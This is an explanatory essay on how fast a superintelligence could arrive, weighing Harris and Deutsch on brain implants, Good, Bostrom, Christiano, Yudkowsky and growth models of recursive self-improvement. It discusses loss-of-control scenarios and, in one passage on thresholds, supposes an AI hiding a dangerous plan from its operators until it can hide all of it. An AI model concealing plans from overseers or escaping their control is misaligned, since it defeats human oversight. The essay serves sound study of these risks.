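# How fast a superintelligence could change the world, and whether brain implants would arrive in time to help

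## The claim that brain implants would come before a sudden superintelligence

A superintelligence would be an AI system much more capable than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff, and people disagree widely about how long it would last. Its length matters because people would need time to notice it and respond. One proposal for keeping up is to connect human brains to computers. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both, and an implant is an interface that sits inside the body.

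Cochlear implants, which give some deaf people hearing, are a familiar technology related to brain implants. The New York Review of Books described the one used by Michael Chorost, a writer who went deaf in 2001, as a kind of brain-computer interface, although it sits in his inner ears rather than his brain. The hope of using such devices to make people cleverer is decades old. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, including an interface so intimate that its users would count as superhumanly intelligent.

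### The exchange between Harris and Deutsch

The claim that implants would arrive before a sudden superintelligence comes from a conversation between Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcast host, and David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the quantum theory of computation. Harris released it as a podcast episode, *Surviving the Cosmos*, in December 2015 and published the transcript in August 2016.

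Deutsch had already explained why superintelligent machines do not frighten him much. Any universal computer, given the right program, can transform information in any way that any other can, and he counts the human brain as a universal computer. On his view, an AI could differ from a person only in knowledge, speed and memory. He thinks people can gain speed and memory too, because the technology that makes better computers will "in the long run" also make better brain implants.

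Harris accepted the premise of equal intelligence for the sake of argument and focused on the difference in speed. He compared the new minds to teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents. In a week, they could do about 20,000 years' worth of scheming, and their goals could drift far from ours in that time.

Deutsch answered that one has to judge a difference in speed against the hardware available. Before the teenagers have done 20,000 years of thinking, he said, they will have done 10,000, and at some moment they will have done just one year and "would like to take us along with them". If they are only five years ahead, people can adopt their better ideas and argue them out of the worse ones. Harris objected that he meant something that could happen "over the course of minutes or hours, not years". Deutsch replied that technology that could do it over years would come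 before technology that could do it over minutes, and that the slower kind "will simply be brain add-on technology", which people can use too.

The figure of a million comes from the speed of computer hardware. Harris (2016) used the same figure in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TED talk from June 2016. Harris reasoned that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT should think a million times faster than the people who built it. Others still argue this way. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the laws of physics permit minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, if not millions or billions. The arithmetic is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether faster circuits would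 get things done proportionately faster.

| Speed compared with a human | Time needed for one year of human thinking | Human thinking done in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | about 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 times | about 9 hours | 19 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 32 seconds | 19,000 years |

The bottom row shows a problem with Deutsch's first answer. If the fast minds start at full speed, they complete one year of thinking 32 seconds after someone switches them on, and five years in under three minutes. Nobody can absorb or rebut five years of ideas in three minutes. So although the minds reach one year before they reach 20,000, people get no usable pause in between. Deutsch needs the speed itself to have increased in stages, as his second answer, about brain add-ons, proposes.

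### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Besides raw speed, Harris also worried about self-improvement. He had told Deutsch he feared that machines would improve themselves, "undergo something like an intelligence explosion" and get away from us. An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The name comes from the statistician I. J. Good, but others had been uneasy about intelligent machines before him. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser 2012), quotes Alan Turing's 1951 opinion that thinking machines would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers".

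*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this passage, including the condition, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

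Good's argument gives a reason why each improvement would lead to further improvement, but it doesn't establish how quickly. Under the argument, a round of design could take an afternoon or ten years, and each round could be harder than the one before.

Good himself expected change to be fast by the standards of science, but to take far longer than minutes. In his earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine and other pressing fields would then make "giant strides every month". By "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever moved. An editor's note at the end of the essay cautioned that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would need a very long time to make headway.

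Good's forecasts were poor. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. These errors weaken confidence in his timing much more than in his argument, which does not depend on a date. He also used the million-fold figure in both works, but qualified it in the later one. He wrote that computers would probably pulse about a million times faster than the brain, but that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to do an enormous number of things in parallel. A component a million times faster than a neuron therefore does not by itself make a machine think a million times faster than a person.

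### Deutsch's reply as a set of premises

Deutsch's reply about brain add-ons takes up three short sentences of speech. Written out as an argument it looks something like this, though the list is a reconstruction and probably tidier than what he had in mind:

1. AI will not jump straight to a million times human speed. Its speed will arrive gradually.
2. So there will be a slower stage, in which AI could pull ahead of people over years, before there is a fast stage in which it could do so over minutes.
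3. The technology of the slower stage is technology that people can attach to themselves.
4. So people will get faster along with AI, and will keep up.

Deutsch's claim that speed would arrive gradually is plausible, since most technologies work slowly and badly at first, but it only gives the order of events, not how long each stage would last. Going from human speed to a million times human speed takes about twenty doublings. If each doubling took a year, people would have two decades to adapt, but if each took a day, they would have less than three weeks. The slower stage would come first in both cases. Deutsch's argument works only if that stage lasts long enough for people to build implants, test them and put them into many people. Good's explosion, if it happened, would be a reason to expect the doublings to get shorter.

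The argument depends mostly on the premise about attaching the technology, which Deutsch has stood by. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) calls it a fallacy to think that AIs are uniquely dangerous because they can run on ever better hardware, "since human thought will be accelerated by the same technology". He points out that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying, and that technology can equalize limits of speed and memory.

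The main strength of this argument is that it corrects Harris's comparison of a future machine with a present-day human. The people who meet a very fast AI will have lived through the slower stage and will have the tools it produced, including slower AIs, so the fair comparison is with them. How much this helps depends on what the tools do for a person. Deutsch's point about the universality of computation shows that no law of physics prevents a human mind from being faster or having more memory. He told Harris that adding memory to the brain is easy "in principle", meaning that it breaks no physical law, but surgeons would need more than that to do it. He also said that better computers would bring better implants "in the long run", which is weak support when the dispute is about what happens soon enough. Universality also leaves open whether attaching a fast processor to a person would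 make the person think faster or only give a slow thinker a fast tool.

### Harris's second objection

Harris asked, without disputing the order of the stages, what would happen if building superhuman AI turned out to be easier than "cracking the neural code", learning how the brain represents information well enough to design implants that link people to such an AI. People might even need a superintelligent AI to tell them how to make the link. The AI would then have to come first, and if its goals differed slightly from ours, we would find out only once we could no longer control it.

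Harris argued more fully in the TED talk that building superintelligent AI alone is likely to be easier than building it and also completing the neuroscience needed to join it seamlessly to our minds. He said companies and governments will see themselves as in a race to win the world, so they will probably do whatever is easier first. He added that people would normally want to settle safety worries about a technology before putting it inside their heads.

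Part of this is close to a truism, because building AI plus a perfect link to the brain can't be easier than building AI alone. But Deutsch only needs a modest implant to be ready alongside a modest AI, then a better one alongside a better AI, with people never falling far behind. To refute him, someone would have to show that even the modest implant is harder to make than the AI it has to match, or that it takes much longer to reach people because it requires surgery. Both are engineering questions, and neither man offered evidence on either.

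Harris then asked whether Deutsch thought the scenario impossible in principle or merely unlikely. Deutsch called it "a bit implausible", given what it assumes about how fast some things can happen relative to others. Even if the speeds turned out that way "by bad luck", he said, we would face the kind of gap in values that would separate us from our descendants in 20,000 years, and he did not think such a gap had to be a horror. Harris thought his scenario was worse because the change would happen quickly and to people now alive.

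Later in the conversation, Deutsch agreed that no deep principle prevents the nightmare, and he distinguished what must be true from what we can achieve "if we play our cards right". The claim that people can in principle understand whatever an AI understands is of the first kind. His claim that brain add-ons would arrive early is much better read as a judgement of plausibility, though he stated it flatly in the exchange. Evidence about rates of progress can count for or against that judgement.

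### Three durations that the exchange runs together

Harris speaks of "something that can happen over the course of minutes or hours", but it is hard to tell what he is referring to, because he had just mentioned the machines' thinking, their goals and their behaviour. Deutsch's answer is about technology to make "it" happen more slowly, and what he means by "it" is no clearer. They could be talking about at least three different durations.

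The claim involves three different speeds. The first is how fast AI improves. "Takeoff" here means how long that improvement takes, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Harris had been reading, sorts takeoffs by their length. The second is how fast the world changes as a result, meaning how long it takes for an AI's abilities to produce new weapons, drugs, factories or stolen money. The third is how fast people respond, measured from a harmful event to an effective countermeasure. This includes the time to notice the event, understand it, decide what to do and do it.

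An AI can improve quickly without changing the world quickly, and the reverse is also possible. An AI might redesign itself overnight, then wait a year for a factory to make the chips it needs. Another might hardly improve for a year and still empty a bank's accounts in an afternoon, while the bank took a week to find out. People are in danger when the world changes faster than they can respond, and the speed at which AI improves matters mostly because it affects whether that happens. Harris's 20,000 years of thought in a week is a claim about thinking, and he did not explain how it would lead to humans losing control of the world within that week. Deutsch's argument has a similar gap. Faster thinking might help people with implants understand and decide sooner, but they would still have to wait for the laboratory result, the vote or the delivery.

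Whether brain implants come before superintelligence depends on when each arrives, so the length of the takeoff can't settle the question alone. If useful implants are still thirty years away when a ten-year takeoff begins, they will come too late to support Deutsch's claim. But his claim could still hold with a takeoff that lasts only a week, provided good implants are already common.

Whether speed arrives gradually, and whether the slower stage lasts long enough to be useful, depends on how short a cycle of self-improvement can become, how much automating research would speed up AI progress, and how quickly a superintelligence could act compared with how quickly people and institutions react. Whether people can keep up by attaching the technology to themselves depends on what implants do now, what they would have to do to serve as a safeguard, and whether implants or superintelligence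 is likely to be ready first.

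## Choosing what to time when measuring takeoff

A forecast that takeoff will last a year means little unless the forecaster says when the year starts and ends and what they are measuring. Harris and Deutsch skipped this step, but others have attempted it. Some measure how fast an AI's abilities grow in calendar time, some look at AI's effect on the world economy, and some ask whether a single project leaves all the others behind. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same events.

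### Bostrom's categories and formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. On this scale, Harris was worried about a fast takeoff. Deutsch expected technology that works over years to come first, and that timescale fits a moderate takeoff.

Bostrom also gave a formula for the speed. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, states it like this:

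Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. The rate of progress is the first divided by the second. If effort triples while improvements become twice as hard to find, progress speeds up by half. Progress can also slow down despite more effort, falling to half its old rate if effort doubles while improvements become four times as hard to find.

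Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply. A human-level AI would attract money and researchers, and after a point he called the crossover, the system would do most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, could well fall, because the AI might quickly read everything people have written or its owners might buy it far more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

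The formula is true by definition, so the conclusion depends on Bostrom's assumptions about the two quantities. The reading guide gives reasons to doubt those assumptions. An AI that learned to read by working through most of the internet would not have a large body of unread text left when it reached human level, and a project that could gain a lot from cheap extra hardware would probably have bought it already. The crossover may also be a long way off. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement.

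The start and end of the interval, human-level AI and superintelligence, are also hard to define. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, notes that the criteria for takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. An AI can beat most experts at mathematics while failing at things a competent office worker does daily, so people will disagree about when it reached human level. For superintelligence, Bostrom distinguishes a machine that greatly outperforms individual people from one that outperforms all of humanity combined. Reaching the first might take a year, and reaching the second might take several more.

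### Christiano's economic test

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) avoided these problems by defining takeoff in terms of world output instead of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. He treated economic growth as an indicator of other large effects, including military ones.

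To double in four years, world output would have to grow about 19% a year. At recent rates, it takes roughly 25 years to double. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost every takeoff would count as slow, because three ordinary years of 3% growth followed by a year of doubling multiply output by about 2.2.

The test is convenient because statisticians already measure output, but output can fail to reflect how capable or dangerous an AI is. Suppose AI makes half the goods in the economy ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone. A basket that cost $100 now costs $55. If AI had made those goods ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would cost just over $50. Measured output would be nearly the same in both cases, although the technology would be very different. An AI could also become dangerous before it has had time to affect the economy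 much.

### Whether one project outruns the rest

An older debate was partly about who would hold the lead. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued on a blog about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky helped found, has published the exchange as a book.

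Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and build on each other's work. Yudkowsky expected AI to reach superintelligence rapidly through its own contributions and added computing power. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he thought this could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, "depending on what point you measured from".

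Hanson especially doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, and he repeated this criticism in his review of Bostrom's book. This is a doubt about the gap in capability between the leader and everyone else, which can be wide even when the lead in time is short. Shulman (2011) pointed out that a state only a few months ahead in AI might be many technological generations ahead once its own intelligence explosion began. If a generation of weapons normally takes two years to develop and AI speeds up the work twentyfold, a six-month lead equals five generations.

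One can also read Hanson's side as a claim about how tightly people and AI are coupled. People can use AIs, learn from them and copy good ideas from each other, so they may speed up along with AI. This is close to Deutsch's position, though Hanson's version doesn't require brain implants.

### One scenario under each definition

Suppose world output grows 3% a year until AI reaches human level. The AI then becomes superintelligent within twelve months, during which output still grows by 3% because companies have had little time to put the new systems to work. Output doubles the following year.

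Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate because it lasted twelve months. By Christiano's test it is fast, because output grew by less than 13% in the four years before the year it doubled. The scenario doesn't determine whether one project got far ahead of the others. The same takeoff could have happened in a single secret laboratory, or in six companies a few weeks apart.

A takeoff can also be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Suppose weaker AI raises growth to 20% a year for four years, which slightly more than doubles output. Then one laboratory's system goes from human level to superintelligence over a weekend, and output doubles again within a year. This is roughly what Harris feared, so predicting a "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense does not rule out Harris's scenario.

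### Arguments for a sudden jump

Bostrom suggested that a single missing insight might hold up human-level AI while everything else was ready. Whoever found it might then take AI from below human level to far above it in one step. Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often arrive this way. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than a slight improvement on one that already flew. Before the atomic bomb, no single bomb had destroyed even a tenth of a city.

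Christiano accepts that individual projects often make sudden gains when they adopt a good idea, but he thinks the leading projects rarely do, because they have already made the easy gains. *Superintelligence 6* adds that one could say of any technology that a missing insight might produce a jump, so this gives no special reason to expect one in AI. That seems right to me about how common such jumps are, though the atomic bomb suggests they can happen.

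Yudkowsky also appeals to evolution. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells it, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed fairly little, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. The second step took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of the history of AI research since 1955 is about one year, although the essay acknowledges that the comparison is forced.

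Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could make a huge difference to those abilities once they started to matter. The essay compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap as soon as it hires salespeople. AI companies care about useful abilities from the start, so they should leave fewer such gaps.

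Yudkowsky replied that brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. He inferred that some modest design changes must bring very wide abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI researchers could come across such a change. The human case shows that such a jump is possible, but Christiano's answer is a reason to think it less likely in a field where thousands of engineers are looking for exactly those abilities. The essay concludes that the analogy deserves little weight.

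Thresholds are a further reason to expect a jump. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 more, the reaction dies out, and if they lead to 1,001, it keeps growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement could behave similarly, with a tiny gain in ability separating an AI whose improvements die out from one whose improvements keep leading to more. The essay objects that nothing in AI obviously corresponds to the loss of neutrons, since an AI that finds one improvement keeps it and can look for another. Whether later improvements come faster or slower depends on the mathematics of feedback.

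A threshold can also depend on the AI's situation. An AI that could hide 95% of a dangerous plan from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that could hide all of it might act. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide things grew smoothly.

### Arguments for continuity

Christiano mainly argues that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself, so an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. If some AI could improve itself beyond recognition in a day, he argues, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would have set off the takeoff. Deutsch similarly claims that the slower technology comes first.

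Yudkowsky objects that this argument relies too heavily on the word "before," because the mediocre system might arrive five years earlier or five days earlier. He grants that there is always some precursor, and says that people looking back will always be able to find one.

Christiano bases his answer about the length of the gap on how much money and how many people a field attracts. When many well-funded groups compete, they try every promising small improvement, and progress is the sum of these improvements. Chess engines and ships, which many people worked on for a long time, improved along fairly regular curves. He explains the sudden success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, partly by a large company entering a field where individual programmers had set the pace. He expected AI to attract hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars, which would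 leave few chances for a jump like that.

Yudkowsky doubts that investment will go to the approach that works, because even a large industry can overlook it. Military research was already a vast field when a few physicists built the first atomic pile, and plenty of people were spending money on transport when the Wright brothers built their wind tunnel. He also thinks weaker AIs will have little visible effect on the economy, because regulators can delay products such as self-driving cars for years, while a hostile superintelligence would not wait for regulatory approval.

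They also disagreed about what we can learn from smooth curves. Language models' scores on a standard text-prediction benchmark had improved fairly steadily, but the writer Gwern pointed out that nobody could have predicted from those scores when a model would become useful for writing or programming. Christiano offered to predict gradual change in revenue, jobs or any other measure Yudkowsky preferred. Yudkowsky had none to suggest that would distinguish their views well before the end.

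It seems better to assume by default that abilities companies measure and sell will improve gradually. That assumption is less reliable for consequences, because an ability can improve steadily for years before it becomes good enough for someone to do serious harm with it. A prediction of a large jump soon still needs its own evidence, and a list of past inventions that arrived suddenly is fairly weak evidence, because one can make an equally long list of inventions that didn't.

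### How likely people have thought each outcome

Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, still gave a fast one about a one in three chance. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put 69% on his four-year doubling coming first, down about 4% after his debate with Yudkowsky. Readers in a small survey also moved toward Yudkowsky's view. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave 70% to a fast takeoff in the intuitive sense and about 85% to one as defined by Christiano's test. The difference came entirely from the definition, since his view of the future was the same in both cases.

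None of these figures is the probability of a takeoff on Harris's timescale of minutes or hours. Christiano's definition of "fast" includes the twelve-month climb described above, and would include a climb of several years if AI had little effect on output during that time.

In 2023 Christiano argued that AI's revenue was already evidence for slow takeoff. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff expects general AI systems to earn somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before explosive growth begins, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. If revenue reaches $1 billion a year without explosive growth, two steps are ruled out, and the odds should shift toward slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, four are ruled out and the factor is 3, which would lower a one in three chance of fast takeoff to about one in seven. But a believer in fast takeoff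 may think language models are the wrong kind of AI, in which case their revenue is hardly relevant.

Evidence from 2025 points slightly the other way. Christiano and Yudkowsky had struggled to find a near-term disagreement, but they eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. The 2022 essay had recommended updating "a little" toward Yudkowsky if this happened. That is about right, because progress can be faster than Christiano expected and still be smooth.

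Takeoff is also more likely to count as "fast" under Christiano's test if superintelligence is only a few years away. Weaker AI may then not have time to spread through the economy and double its output first, even if the technology improves smoothly.

### Whether continuity helps Deutsch

If Christiano is right, Deutsch is probably right that a slower stage comes first. But Christiano's "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that criticises his reply about chimpanzees, says the continuous takeoff he describes is still much faster than in any mainstream view.

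*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with simple arithmetic. The example assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The table holds human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
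| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and any ordinary growth in human output takes it past double. It then doubles again in a single year, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Yet the economy looks normal in year 1, and three years later AI produces as much as all of humanity. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would come almost without warning, and the takeoff would count as fast. In this model, the line between slow and fast is where AI output roughly triples every year.

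*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, makes the same point using Everest. The mountain's face is continuous, because each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but it is still dangerously steep to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. He predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

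Four years is much longer than Harris's minutes or hours. It would give people time to notice what was happening, argue about it, and use the weaker AIs to study the stronger ones. The extra time helps brain implants less, because the AI they are meant to match keeps improving while people develop them. If AI output triples each year, a five-year implant project will finish when AI output is 243 times what it was at the start. Deutsch could still be right if implant development sped up just as much, but smooth growth in AI output doesn't ensure that.

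## Working out how short a cycle of self-improvement can become

Deutsch's argument depends on the slower stage of AI progress lasting a good while, and it won't last if each doubling of AI's ability takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years, approaches four years but never exceeds it, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. After the first eighteen, all the rest happen within eight minutes. This is the simplest mathematical way to get Harris's "minutes".

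The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of inductive inference. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once AI systems matched the research capacity of the whole computer science community, the halving time would itself halve, and it would keep falling as the machines multiplied. The neater series above comes from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who retells the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In his version, each doubling of computer speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in half the time.

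In Solomonoff's equations, the date also depended on the budget. If one year's budget could buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the entire human field, capacity became infinite after 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that budget, it took 21.5 years. He didn't believe capacity would really become infinite, and wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. With his middle budget, which gave a date about 11 years out, he thought a hundredfold growth in research capacity was very likely. He compared the result to presenting people with relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

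### The growth equation

Most recent models replace the series with a smooth equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, k is a constant, and p is the growth exponent. If p is 1, doubling the AI's capability doubles its rate of improvement, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, and capability becomes infinite at a definite date. Mathematicians call that date a singularity, and futurists took the term from them.

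| Growth exponent p | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until capability is infinite, if the first doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | never |
| 1 | the same | never |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 6.8 years |
| 2 | half as long | 4 years |
| 3 | a quarter as long | 2.7 years |

The series of 2, 1 and 1/2 years is the row for p = 2.

Ord writes this exponent as r, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use r for returns to research effort, a measure of whether added AI research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of new ideas. The two quantities are easy to confuse because they pass 1 together in the models these papers use, but they can differ at other values. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, relate them by p = 1 + β(r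 − 1), where p is the exponent, r is returns to research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If r is 1.4, then p is 1.2 when β is 0.5, and 1.8 when β is 2.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the AI's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers its owner can run. But twice as many researchers usually do less than twice as much useful work, because they duplicate one another's efforts, and further progress gets harder once the easy ideas have been found. If the extra researchers outweigh both effects, p is above 1, but measurements so far haven't settled whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines an explosion by this threshold, which in its model is the same as reaching infinity in finite time.

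Ord points out that a model like this describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, because the AI gets cheaper to run but no more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### A worked example

Take p = 1.5, and suppose the growth rate rises tenfold in 18 months. "Growth rate" here means growth in proportion to current capability, like the interest rate on a bank account. With p = 1.5 it is proportional to the square root of capability. Solving the equation gives

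growth rate = today's growth rate / (1 − t/T)

capability = today's capability / (1 − t/T)²

where T is the date on which the curve becomes vertical. Everything else follows from these two lines.

The growth rate reaches ten times today's when 1 − t/T equals one tenth, which is when t is nine tenths of T. If that happens at month 18, T is month 20.

To make a year's worth of present progress in ten minutes, AI would need a growth rate 52,560 times today's, because a year has 525,600 minutes. It would reach that rate when 1 − t/T equals 1/52,560. One 52,560th of 20 months is about 17 minutes, so this happens about 17 minutes before T. Capability rises as the square of the growth rate, so by then it has multiplied by 52,560 squared, or about 2.8 billion.

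| Time left before the curve is vertical | Growth rate compared with today | Time for a year's present progress | Capability compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 1 | 1 year | 1 |
| 2 months | 10 times | 5 weeks | 100 times |
| 6 days | 100 times | 4 days | 10,000 times |
| 15 hours | 1,000 times | 9 hours | 1 million times |
| 17 minutes | 52,560 times | 10 minutes | 2.8 billion times |

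Harris's timescale does appear on the curve, at the very end. People would first see capability rise a hundredfold over a year and a half, which fits Deutsch's claim about the order of events. That leaves twenty months to build brain implants and put them in people's heads.

The bottom row also depends heavily on the exponent, because the capability column changes with p, while the dates and speeds in the first three columns are the same for any p above 1. With p = 2, capability would need to rise only about 53,000-fold before a year's progress took ten minutes, but with p = 1.39, the value Li and colleagues use for illustration, it would need to rise more than a trillion-fold. Unless software could improve that much on much the same chips, the curve would flatten before progress reached that speed.

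An earlier forecast gives good reason to distrust the last stretch of such a curve. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve with p = 2 to two thousand years of world population, and that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In October 2026, a month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite.

The date is also less precise than the equation suggests. Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random, more often as capability grows. In their main example, the smooth equation has capability becoming infinite at 16.7 months. If each idea improves the AI by 1%, 90% of cases fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each idea doubles the AI's capability, the range widens to between about 10 and 32 months. As the date approaches, the uncertainty stays just as large in proportion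 to the time remaining. Li and colleagues stress that these figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

### Why the length of each round matters

Ord's main objection to using a smooth equation is that real improvement comes in rounds, whereas in the equation every improvement feeds back into research at once. A person or an AI has to design a better system, build it, and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

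His everyday example is a microphone in front of a loudspeaker. The howl rises in steps, because each increase has to travel through the air before the microphone can pick it up again. With 30 metres between them, each step takes about a tenth of a second, which is too short to notice, so the howl seems to rise smoothly. Rounds of AI development can take months or years, which is long enough for the steps to change the mathematics.

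If every round takes the same time, capability can't become infinite by any particular date, because only a finite number of rounds fits before then and each adds a finite amount, however large. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. If an AI adds the square of its capability in each round, its capability would become infinite by some date under the smooth equation. With equal rounds it would stay finite, but still grow faster than any exponential.

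Reaching infinity therefore requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If round n takes 1/n years, the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These lengths shrink towards zero, but their total still grows without limit. It grows very slowly, with a thousand rounds taking about 7.5 years and a million about 14.4. If round n instead takes 1/2^n years, the rounds last 1/2 year, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and their total never exceeds one year.

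The difference is just as large over ordinary spans of time. In the first sequence, it takes about 52,560 rounds, or more than eleven years, for a round to shorten to ten minutes. In the second, the sixteenth round takes eight minutes, and by then the first year is almost over.

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound over the rounds. If an AI's rounds shrink only as 1/n, it never reaches infinity in finite time, even with astronomically large gains per round. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, small and dwindling gains are enough, as long as those gains still add up without limit.

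If the second AI's first round took a year, it would need about a century to reach infinity, so we can learn little about danger from knowing that growth becomes infinite. Ord's theorem classifies growth by where it ends up, but people living through a takeoff care much more about how fast it is next year.

Forecasters often quote doubling times instead of the length of a round, and Ord warns against confusing the two. A round that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Doubling times can therefore shrink towards zero while rounds stay the same length, if each round multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last.

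### Loops of seconds, months and decades

AI improvement doesn't run in a single loop. Ord lists loops that differ in length by a factor of many millions.

The shortest cycles of self-improvement take seconds. A language model normally runs inside software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it instructions and tools and checks its output. A model can rewrite this software and try again almost immediately. Training a new model takes months, and Chan and colleagues put the longest current runs at three months or more. The slowest cycle involves improving chipmaking, because designing a successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits could take decades.

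Takeoff in minutes would look quite plausible if the seconds-long loop could continue indefinitely, but Ord thinks its gains would soon run out, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. The AI might find a better way to organise its notes, then a better way to check its work, but the tenth redesign will probably gain less than the first, and the model doing the redesigning gets no cleverer. To go further, someone has to change the model, so a cycle again takes about as long as training.

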